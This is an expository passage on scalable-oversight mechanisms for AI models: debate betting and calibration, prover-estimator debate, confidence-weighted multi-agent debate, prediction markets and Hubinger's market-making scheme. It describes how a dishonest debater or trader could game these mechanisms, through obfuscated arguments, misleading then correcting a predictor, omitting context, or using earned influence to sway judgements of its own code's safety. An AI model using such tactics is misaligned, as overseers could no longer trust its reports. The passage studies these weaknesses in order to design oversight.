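A shared pot based on the wagering mechanism of Lambert and colleagues would work better. Each side states its probability of winning and puts in 50 points, and their Brier scores determine how the pot is split. If both sides say 0.83, the winner takes 66.5 points and the loser 33.5. Two equally overconfident copies break even on average, so their results alone would not reveal the overconfidence. But a copy that said 0.50 would gain an average of 2.7 points per debate from its overconfident opponent. Using these points as a training reward would push both sides towards calibration.

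A limited budget of points shared across several debates would have a different effect. Suppose a model puts its chances of winning four debates at 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, but in the long run wins only half of its debates. If it is overconfident by the same amount each time, its real chances are 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. The table shows the best way to divide 100 points among the four debates at even odds with the quadratic fee, when the model may keep points it doesn't want to stake.

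| Debate | Stated chance | Stake if it believes this | Real chance | Stake if it knew this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.40 | 0 |

The overconfident model spends everything, while a calibrated one would keep 70 points.

Debates have one advantage for budgeted betting, which is that an observer may already know the overall level of confidence that a binding budget normally hides. The model's average chance of winning should equal its long-run win rate of one half. Each extra point staked corresponds to half a percentage point of confidence, so stakes of 45, 35, 15 and 5, which average 25, convert back to the real chances of 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40, even though the model is overconfident. The calculation works only if the overconfidence is uniform, which nobody seems to have tested.

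A debater can also influence the outcome it is betting on. If it places its stakes before speaking, it has a reason to argue hardest in the debates where it staked the most and neglect the others, much as a participant in a memory experiment could memorise only the words they had bet on. Placing stakes after the last speech but before the verdict avoids this. The judge shouldn't see the stakes either, unless the experiment is about their effect on the judge, because a large bet can help persuade the judge.

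### Winning the debate and being right

Even a perfectly calibrated bet on winning isn't a bet on the claim being true. The difference depends on the judge. Let $p$ be the debater's credence in the claim it defends. Let $j_T$ be the chance that the judge accepts the claim if it is true, and $j_F$ the chance that the judge accepts it if it is false. The probability of winning is

$$w=p\,j_T+(1-p)\,j_F$$

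Suppose the model that gives a probability of 0.10 to the bridge having opened in 1934 has to defend that date. It has found an old newspaper article that seems to support 1934, and it expects the judge to accept the date with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Its chance of winning is therefore 0.63. If it instead has to defend claim A from the running example, its credence is 0.95, but the supporting argument is long and technical. The judge would accept the claim with a probability of only 0.4 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the chance of winning is about 0.40. The model should therefore bet more on the 1934 date than on claim A, even though it thinks the date is much less likely to be true.

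An observer who knew how the judge behaves could work backwards:

$$p=\frac{w-j_F}{j_T-j_F}$$

A bet on winning is weaker evidence of the debater's credence in a claim when $j_T$ and $j_F$ are closer together. If the judge is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, the bet is no evidence of that credence. Policy debates like those of Prasad and Nguyen often have no agreed truth to bet on, so Prasad and Nguyen's results concern only confidence in winning.

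If bets are settled by which side is right, someone has to establish the truth later, at least for a random sample of debates. Without such checks, a debate can only reward persuasion, and its usefulness depends on how far persuasion favours the true side.

### Measuring the advantage of the true side

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of this called the *agent score difference*. An experimenter runs the procedure twice on each question, once with a model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let $p_\top$ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer in the first run, and $p_\bot$ the probability it gives to the false answer in the second. Then

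$$\text{ASD}=\log p_\top-\log p_\bot$$

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add to 1, because they come from separate runs. They correspond to $j_T$ and $j_F$ above.

Earlier experiments on debate mostly measured how often the judge reached the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show the problem with this measure by imagining a judge who believes whatever the model says. In a quick test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate despite providing no oversight. The judge's agent score difference is zero, because the model would have done just as well by lying.

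Their own experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the debaters were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek V3. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced the logarithms with a squared-error version, which simplifies to $2(p_\top-p_\bot)$.

| Procedure | Agent score difference | Gap between $p_\top$ and $p_\bot$ |
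|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone, no arguments | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One written argument for one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

In *consultancy*, the judge questions a single model that argues for one side. The judge did much worse with consultancy than with no help, probably because it was easy to mislead in conversation. A bet on winning could also reveal more about a model's credence in its assigned answer if the model is in a debate rather than a consultancy. As that credence goes from 0 to 1, the model's chance of being believed rises by about 70 percentage points in a debate but only about 16 in a consultancy.

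Debate helped the judge only slightly. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 when it worked alone. The judge could evidently solve most of these problems itself, so they are a weak test of a method meant for questions beyond the judge's ability. The models lied only because the researchers told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie better. In debates, more persuasive models tended to give the true side a larger advantage, which is encouraging, but this trend comes from only five debater set-ups.

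### An opponent who only sets the odds

Debate has a weakness that better judges wouldn't fix. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides the possible values of the smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these ten sub-claims must be false. In the original form of debate, the opponent has to say which one and will probably guess wrong, so the debate continues on a true sub-claim and the dishonest debater wins. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It also arose unintentionally in earlier experiments.

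Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job. In *prover-estimator debate*, one model, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The rules are as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
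2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. It then lists sub-claims that would settle the claim.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A program draws one combination using those probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true.
5. If the prover said "too low", it gains 1 point minus the estimator's earlier probability if the claim comes out true, and loses that probability if it comes out false. If it said "too high", these payments are reversed. The estimator's payoff is always the opposite of the prover's.
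6. The prover chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for larger payments. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Step 5 is a bet at fixed odds set by the estimator's probability. The prover chooses the claim and which side to bet on, but not the size of the stake. Like a bookmaker, the estimator loses on average only if the prover can tell which of its probabilities are wrong. An estimator that gave a probability of 0.83 to claims that were true half the time would lose an average of 0.33 points to a prover that always said "too high".

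In the example of the large number, the estimator doesn't need to find the factor. It assigns a probability of zero to the claim that the number is prime and 0.9 to each of the ten sub-claims. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, a bet that some range is free of factors wins 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero.

This also shows why the estimator has to give probabilities for combinations. If it treated the ten sub-claims as independent, it would give a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, that all of them are true. That would contradict its earlier estimate of zero, and the prover could collect 0.35 points on average by saying "too low". The estimator avoids the contradiction by putting all of its probability on combinations with exactly one false sub-claim.

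### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of times the prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. An honest prover with a suitable argument can earn at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on average, against any estimator. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

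$$\frac{\text{share of questions answered correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as one likes if the estimator has enough computing power. Together, these mean that a prover loses reward by answering incorrectly. If the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then makes its best response, a prover with close to the highest possible reward must be right on nearly all questions.

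For an argument to be suitable, the prover must be able to answer every sub-claim that could come up, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority means reversing at least a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 10, since a single error breaks the chain.

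With three levels of sub-claims, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/256 of a point when $\rho$ is 4 but 1/10,000 when $\rho$ is 10. A single bet in the last round can win or lose up to a whole point, so training would need many debates to detect such small averages. The researchers suggest that a program could check mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step, leaving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

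An unstable argument can make an honest prover lose, but it doesn't let a dishonest one win, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments. An earlier version of the theorem had an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.

Several gaps remain between the theorem and a working system. The bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round, so each claim can have only a few sub-claims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each debate, and relies on human judgement being right about the final, simplest claims.

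### Confidence as a weight in group discussion

Many researchers use "debate" for a more cooperative procedure. Several models with no assigned sides answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The group's answer is usually the one most of them give after revising.

Debate between models often works no better than a vote without any discussion. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, explain why with an earlier mathematical model of debate. Each agent's opinion is a set of counts, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. Suppose five identical agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so each has a 0.6 chance of being right. After a round, every agent adds one count for each of the five answers it has seen. On average, three of those are right,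 so the agent has six counts out of ten for the right answer, and its chance of being right is still 0.6. In the model, discussion can change individual opinions, but it doesn't raise the expected chance of being right.

Confidence can change the expected chance of being right if agents give more weight to confident answers. Suppose right answers have an average confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5, and each answer adds its confidence to the counts instead of adding 1. The expected chance of being right then rises from 0.6 to about 0.64 after one round. It stays at 0.6 if every answer has a confidence of 0.8, and it falls if wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones. Among identical agents, the group benefits from discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and general overconfidence does no harm by itself.

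Zhu and colleagues trained agents with a reward for right answers plus a log score on their stated confidence from 0 to 10, partly so that agents would learn to use each other's confidence. They also started discussions from a varied set of answers, to make it more likely that at least one was right. Their methods beat ordinary discussion and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions.

Agents can benefit from sharing their confidence without special training. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. They used separate questions to recalibrate each model's confidence, then attached the adjusted number to every answer in the discussion. The table shows the group's accuracy with and without these recalibrated numbers.

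| Questions | With Llama: no confidence | With Llama: confidence | With Phi-4: no confidence | With Phi-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations | 62.1% | 65.5% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Mixed reasoning | 73.0% | 76.7% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Academic subjects | 78.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 69.3% | 72.5% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

Part of the gain could come from how the researchers chose the final answer. When the two models still disagreed, the version with stated confidence took the more confident model's answer, while the version without it chose at random. But the individual models also became more accurate by the last round. Llama's accuracy on mixed reasoning, for example, was 69.3% after an ordinary discussion and 75.0% after one with stated confidence. On academic questions where Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o mini, Phi-4 was also more confident initially, averaging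 81.0 to GPT-4o mini's 71.6. Discussion didn't always help, since Phi-4 got 76.0% of the long calculations right by itself, more than any of the groups.

Choosing the answer with the highest average stated confidence can be a poor rule. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) compared this rule with several others in groups of three, five and seven agents, using a confidence scale from 1 to 5 without recalibration. The best rule varied with the questions and group size, but they single out four as best: majority voting, unanimity, a measure of how far opinions have converged, and a stronger model acting as judge. If the average confidence covers only the agents that gave an answer, an answer from one agent at 5 beats an answer from four agents at 4.

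A group also needs a confidence for its final answer. If two agents agree and their evidence is independent, their confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ combine to

$$\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}$$

If two agents are each 0.8 confident in an answer and their evidence is independent, adding their log-odds gives a combined confidence of 0.94. But agents that have read each other's reasoning, or that learned from similar data, partly repeat the same evidence. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, found that this formula produced overconfidence across 30 combinations of model pairs and tasks. They corrected it by multiplying the combined log-odds by a factor between 0 and 1, fitted on separate questions. With a factor of 0.75, two agents at 0.8 give 0.89, and with a factor of 0.5 they give 0.8, the same as one agent alone. The correction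 improved calibration without changing the order of the answers by confidence.

None of these agents had to give up anything to claim certainty. If training rewarded each agent when its own answer was adopted, every agent would have a reason to report maximum confidence on every question. Limiting each agent's total influence would prevent that. An agent with 100 points to divide among ten questions would have to save them for the answers it was most likely to have right, and the points could replace stated confidence as weights in the discussion.

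Requiring all agents to spend the same budget works poorly when they differ in ability. Suppose one agent is right on 90% of ten questions and another on 50%. If both must spend all 100 points, each has an average weight of 10 per question, although the first should have far more influence. Recalibrating the agents' probabilities would correct this. Letting points carry over would also help, because agents would gain influence when they are right and lose it when they are wrong.

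## Markets as a way to oversee models

A *prediction market* gives accurate agents more influence over a group's answer without anyone setting the weights. Traders buy tickets that pay 1 point if a claim is true. If the tickets trade at 0.70, the market in effect gives the claim a probability of 0.70. Someone overseeing a group of AI models could read that one number instead of comparing many stated probabilities.

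### The price in a market of Kelly bettors

In a market where everyone bets the Kelly stake, the price is the average of the traders' credences, weighted by wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this by balancing the two sides of the market. Let $w_i$ be trader $i$'s share of all the points, $p_i$ its credence and $q$ the price. Traders with a credence above $q$ make the usual Kelly bet on the claim, a share $(p_i-q)/(1-q)$ of their points. Those with a credence below $q$ spend a share $(q-p_i)/q$ on tickets against it, which cost $1-q$ each. One ticket of each kind costs 1 point in total, exactly what the winner receives, so the market balances when traders buy equal numbers of both:

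$$\sum_{p_i>q}\frac{w_i\,(p_i-q)}{q(1-q)}=\sum_{p_i<q}\frac{w_i\,(q-p_i)}{q(1-q)}$$

The denominators cancel, and because the shares add up to 1, what remains is

$$q=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Suppose two traders have 50 points each and credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in a claim. A ticket for the claim is priced at 0.7 points. The first trader spends 33.3 points on tickets for the claim and the second spends 14.3 on tickets against it, so each gets 47.6 tickets. If the claim is true, they end with about 64 and 36 points. If it is false, they end with about 17 and 83.

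These results follow Bayes' rule. A Kelly bet multiplies a trader's share by $p_i/q$ if the claim is true and by $(1-p_i)/(1-q)$ if it is false. A statistician who started with probability $w_i$ that trader $i$ is the one to trust would update it by the same factor. If each trader has the same credence in the next claim as in this one, the next price will be 0.76 after a true claim and 0.57 after a false one, because the more accurate trader will have a larger share.

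Beygelzimer and colleagues also limit how badly such a market can do. Over any series of claims, a trader's share grows by a factor of $e^{L-L_i}$, where $L$ is the market's total log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) and $L_i$ is the trader's. No share can exceed 1, so

$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is now the starting share. With ten equally rich traders, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most 2.3, whether there are ten claims or ten thousand. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

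The proofs assume that traders take the price as given and bet the full Kelly amount. If trader $i$ bets only a fraction $\lambda_i$ of that amount, their weight in the price becomes $\lambda_i w_i$, so a rich trader who bets cautiously can have the same influence as a poorer one who bets the full amount. Traders who fully trusted one another's judgement wouldn't trade at all, because an offer to bet would be evidence that the other side knew something they didn't.

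### What happened when language models traded

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) describes small betting markets among copies of Claude Opus 4.8. All bets went into a pool, which the winners shared in proportion to their bets on the right outcome. In one set-up, three agents observed the same hidden fact through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. In each of five 40-round runs, the agent with the perfect sensor finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth.

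Ideal bettors would have produced much the same result. The perfect sensor adds 0.325 more per round to its owner's log wealth than the sensor with a 10% error rate, so after 40 rounds its owner should typically be about 440,000 times richer than the next agent. But these agents were not ideal bettors. In one market, the other two agents ended with nothing, which can't happen to a Kelly bettor because it always keeps some points on every outcome it thinks possible.

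In a second set-up, two agents received identical information, so they should have ended equally rich. They did in two of the five markets and didn't in two others. In the fifth, nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred, which left the payout undefined. Qian explains that the agents tended to bet everything, so an agent could be eliminated for good in a single round if it happened to bet differently from the other. Their wealth therefore reflected luck as well as knowledge.

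Qian's main result was that differences in the agents' growth rates matched differences in their information to within 0.05 per round. This is weaker evidence about betting because Qian calculated the growth rates from probabilities the agents stated, and the differences necessarily match when those probabilities are exactly right.

### Paying traders to improve the last forecast

An ordinary market needs at least two people who disagree. If one model knows something about a claim and all the others know that they know nothing, nobody will take the other side of its bet. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solves this with a *market scoring rule*. A sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. Once the truth is known, each trader receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report it replaced.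 With the log score, a trader that moves the probability from $q$ to $r$ receives

$$b\ln\frac{r}{q}\ \text{ if the claim is true}\qquad\qquad b\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\ \text{ if it is false}$$

where $b$ sets the size of the payments. The trader can't change the previous report, so an agent that maximises expected points should report its credence, as with any proper score. With a single trader, the market is simply a scoring rule.

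When all the payments are added up, the intermediate reports cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first and last reports, however many traders take part. For a yes-or-no claim that starts at 0.50, with $b=100$, the sponsor can lose at most about 69 points. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that this subsidy gives anyone who disagrees with the current probability a reason to trade. Self-financed wagering mechanisms have no sponsor, so every profit comes from another agent.

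A trader must deposit the most it could lose, so its budget limits how far it can move the price. Raising the price from 0.50 to 0.95 takes 230 points when $b=100$. A trader with a budget of $B$ can raise it from $q$ to at most

$$1-(1-q)\,e^{-B/b}$$

With 20 points the ceiling is 0.59, and the price stops there whether the trader's credence is 0.65 or 0.95.

In the running example, suppose each of the four claims has its own market, starting at 0.50 with $b=100$, and the model has 100 points to spend across all four. If a claim's price is $r$ and the model's credence in it is $p$, another point spent on that claim gains $p/r-1$ on average. The model does best by making this gain equal across all the claims it bets on, so it moves the price of each one to the same fraction of its credence in that claim.

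| Claim | Credence | Points spent | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 68 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 30 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.65 | 2 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The prices of A, B and C are each about 79% of the model's credences. As with any binding budget, an observer can use the prices to recover the ratios between the credences, but not the credences themselves. With 358 points, the model could move every price to match its credence.

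The same limit restrains a trader that wants to mislead. Moving a price from 0.50 to 0.99 requires risking 391 points, and a manipulator with 100 points can reach only 0.82. Manipulation also gives other traders a chance to profit. A trader with a credence of 0.20 would expect to gain about 89 points by moving the price from 0.82 down to 0.20, but would need 141 points to do it. Budgets therefore restrain manipulation only if the traders who would correct it have enough points.

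### A market that settles on the judge's opinion

Hanson's rule requires the truth to come out eventually. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a scheme for training models on questions where it may not. Like debate, it relies on a judge. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. A model called the predictor gives the probability that the judge will say yes at the end of the process.
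2. A second model, the trader, sees this prediction and writes an argument meant to move it as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor sees the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Training rewards the predictor for being close to the judge's final view at every step, and it rewards the trader for the size of each move. Afterwards, the developers discard the trader and use the predictor to answer questions.

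The name comes from an analogy with someone who can trade on a claim and also change its probability. If the price is $q$ and this person can change the probability to $q'$, each point spent on the right side earns $(q'-q)/q$ when the probability rises and $(q-q')/(1-q)$ when it falls. A larger move earns more in either direction, so a stable price suggests that nobody has found a way to move it. In Hubinger's scheme, arguments move the prediction, and a stable prediction should be what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that matters.

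The argument for honesty is that the trader can profit in the next round by exposing its own misleading evidence. Suppose it uses a misleading statistic to move the prediction from 0.60 to 0.90. It can then earn twice as much by exposing the statistic and bringing the prediction down to 0.30. A predictor that has learned to expect this won't react to the statistic, so the trader earns nothing by using it. Hubinger suggests letting the trader question a saved copy of its earlier self, which would make lies easier to expose.

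The trader must care only about its next move. If it maximised its total reward, it could mislead the predictor and then correct it, moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.9. That would earn 1.2, while going straight to 0.9 would earn 0.4. Hubinger thinks developers could check for this kind of short-sightedness more easily than for the weaker kind that debate needs, in which a model may plan within a debate but not beyond it.

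Under Hanson's market scoring rule, a trader that moves the price away from the truth loses points on average. In Hubinger's scheme, the trader gains from a move in either direction and has no points to lose, so the scheme favours the truth only to the extent that the judge can see through bad arguments. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince the judge even after every rebuttal, a weakness the scheme shares with debate.

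Commenters on Hubinger's post raise several objections. There may be no stable prediction if the trader can find, for every answer, something that would change the judge's mind. An early argument might also persuade the judge to stop reading, which would prevent any later correction. And a judge may need far longer to reach a settled view than any training question allowed. One commenter gives the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea.

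Another objection is that the scheme can't handle questions as complex as debate can. Suppose a judge can add just two numbers at a time and must find the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the opponent can dispute one half of the sum, then half of that half, and reach a single number in about ten steps. In Hubinger's scheme, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half of the list, so the arguments must cover all 1,023 additions.

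Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor is right about both halves of a sum, the judge needs to check only one addition. But this allows circular arguments. A predictor that wrongly outputs 2 + 5 = 8 could support it with 8 − 5 = 2, and support that with 2 + 5 = 8. Breaking the cycle requires arguments that always lead to simpler questions. Such arguments are easy to find in arithmetic but much harder to find for a question about politics.

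*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the scheme beyond yes-or-no questions and shows why the timing of the reward matters. In its example, a judge gives an event a probability of 0.10. One fact raises it to 0.40, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 0.20. By the judge's estimate at each point, the first fact alone improves the expected log score by 0.31, and the two together by only 0.04. A model rewarded immediately therefore has an incentive to leave out the second fact.

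Their mechanism waits until the discussion ends, then rewards each contribution according to how much it improved the judge's decision in light of everything said. This still doesn't guarantee that the best information comes out. If a false rebuttal is easy to make and answering it takes more effort than the right decision is worth, a model has no reason to raise the correct point.

### Testing the scheme without wallets

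In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version using only prompts. One model played both roles. As the market maker, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a prediction between 0 and 1. As the trader, it wrote one sentence to raise or lower that prediction as much as possible, without making anything up. The market maker then judged again, taking the earlier arguments into account. The process ended after ten judgements, or once the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another.

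The researchers compared the accuracy of the final judgement with that of the first. They tested 16 models on common misconceptions, ethical dilemmas from online forums, general knowledge, everyday morality and judgements of fairness. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for each family of models:

| Family | Misconceptions | Dilemmas | General knowledge | Everyday morality | Fairness |
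|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The averages combine very different results. Qwen 14B gained 20.1 points on fairness, while the largest Qwen model gained 0.4. Llama's gain on misconceptions comes almost entirely from its 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 17.0 points, while the other three Llama models averaged 1.0. OpenAI's two open-weight models lost accuracy in eight of ten tests. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but still have errors to correct.

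The market maker also made several more attempts before its final judgement, so the gains may partly come from extra thinking. Asking it to reconsider the same number of times without any arguments would separate this effect from that of the arguments. The stopping rule is also loose, since it treats predictions of 0.58, 0.49 and 0.42 as settled even though the answer has changed from yes to no and the predictions are still falling.

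Gho and colleagues give few details of their comparison with debate. They say their method was up to 8% more accurate, but that debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point. A follow-up by much the same team, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested a different kind of market, in which ten agents traded under Hanson's rule. It found the opposite ranking when one agent tried to mislead the others, with debate reaching 74.0% accuracy and the market 67.6%. When nine agents tried to mislead, debate fell to 44.0% and the market only to 59.6%.

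Gho and colleagues' traders had no budgets, so a trader could make a bad argument in every round without losing influence. The researchers also didn't train the models, so traders got no reward for moving the prediction. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes), which came earlier, also left out the training step. Gho and colleagues' results are evidence about how one-sentence challenges affect a model's answers, but they don't test budgets.

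The follow-up gave its agents wallets, and its results with nine misleading agents are consistent with those agents losing money and influence from one question to the next. Resetting everyone's balance after each question would show how much of the market's advantage comes from these losses. The study also reports that accuracy rose to 75.2% when the nine skipped expensive bets. But a program imposed that rule, so the result doesn't show that models with a budget would choose to skip such bets.

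### Budgeted traders in logical induction

Limits on losses are essential to *logical induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory can't do this because it requires certainty about every logical consequence of what a reasoner already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at its stated price.

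"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. Its criterion is roughly that no trading strategy a computer can run in a reasonable time may earn unlimited profit from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner prices two statements at $0.60 and $0.70, although they can't both be true. A trader that sells one share of each receives $1.30 and will have to pay out at most $1. If the reasoner kept making this mistake, the trader's profit would have no limit, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually stop making it.

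Without the limit on risk, no reasoner could meet the criterion. A trader could double its stake after every loss until it won, take the profit and start again. This would make money even against sensible prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that its credences become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns to assign about 10% probability to a distant digit of π being a 7, if there is no quick way to predict such digits. They call the algorithm impractical because it wastes computation and may take extremely long to reach good credences. The theory shows that limited traders can be enough to make prices coherent, but it doesn't show that a few language models would be enough.

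### Claims that nobody can settle

A market rewards a good track record only if someone can establish what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) makes the general point that a market needs a trusted way to turn events into a clear result. Many of the questions meant for debate have no such process. Another model could decide the outcome, but if it shares the traders' mistakes, the market will reward those mistakes.

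If traders know that a market will pay out on its own final price, each should bet on what the others will say, and any price that everyone expects can sustain itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market in which traders predicted whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. Those prices correctly predicted 75% of the replications, but this isn't evidence that settling on the final price works, because the traders had expected real results to decide their payments.

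*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can score traders without anyone verifying the outcome. After each report, there is some chance that the market closes. All but a few traders then receive a log score that treats the final report as the true probability. If that report is 0.80, an earlier report of 0.80 scores −0.500 and one of 0.70 scores −0.526. A trader should therefore forecast what a later, better-informed trader will report, and for an ideal reasoner that forecast equals its own credence. The argument fails if later traders know no more than earlier ones or share a false belief with them.

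Random checks are safer where they are possible. Suppose an operator investigates one claim in ten, chosen at random, and refunds all bets on the rest. If traders bet on one claim at a time and can't tell which ones the operator will check, the Kelly stake doesn't change, because a refunded bet has no effect on the bankroll. The operator does only a tenth of the investigations, but track records take ten times as long to build. Random checks can't help with claims that no investigation could settle.

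### Copies of one model

A company could fill a market with thousands of copies of its best model, which would solve the problem of thin trading but add little information. The follow-up to Gho and colleagues' study measured this with copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation $\rho$ between two copies' errors was about 0.70. The study estimates the number of independent forecasters that $N$ agents are worth as

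$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

which gives about 1.4 for ten copies and can never exceed 1.43, however many there are. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy showed no clear improvement as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40.

Training on people's preferences between answers seems to cause part of the correlation. In one family of open models, such training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at eight billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Mixing Llama with a Qwen model made ten agents worth about 2.3 independent forecasters, up from 1.4. All of these models are small or old by current standards, and the test used common misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to share errors.

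Copies of one model can still be useful if they know different things. Luo and colleagues distinguish agents that disagree because they have seen different information from agents that start with different beliefs. Copies that each read a different set of documents belong to the first group, and a market could combine what they found. Copies that have all read the same material differ mostly by chance, so the price is close to an average of repeated answers from one model, with extra weight for copies that have been lucky.

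### Wealth earned in one subject and spent in another

A market weights each trader's probability by the trader's wealth, even if that wealth was earned on a different subject. Suppose a model has earned 90 points on trivia, a specialist has 10, and the market moves on to medical claims, 60% of which are true. The specialist gives each claim a probability of 0.6 and the trivia model gives 0.8, so the first price is 0.78. It will typically take 21 settled claims for the two to become equally wealthy, and until then the less accurate trader has most of the weight. Qian's best-informed agent should have built up a 440,000-fold lead in 40 rounds. If the trivia model started with that lead over the specialist, it would take about 124 claims.

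The problem is most serious for claims that nobody can check. A model could earn points on questions with quick answers, then use them to set the price of a claim about something like the safety of its own code, and no later result would reduce its influence. Giving traders a separate bankroll for each subject would prevent this, but they would have no track record on the uncheckable subjects, so the operator would have to decide how much weight to give each trader.
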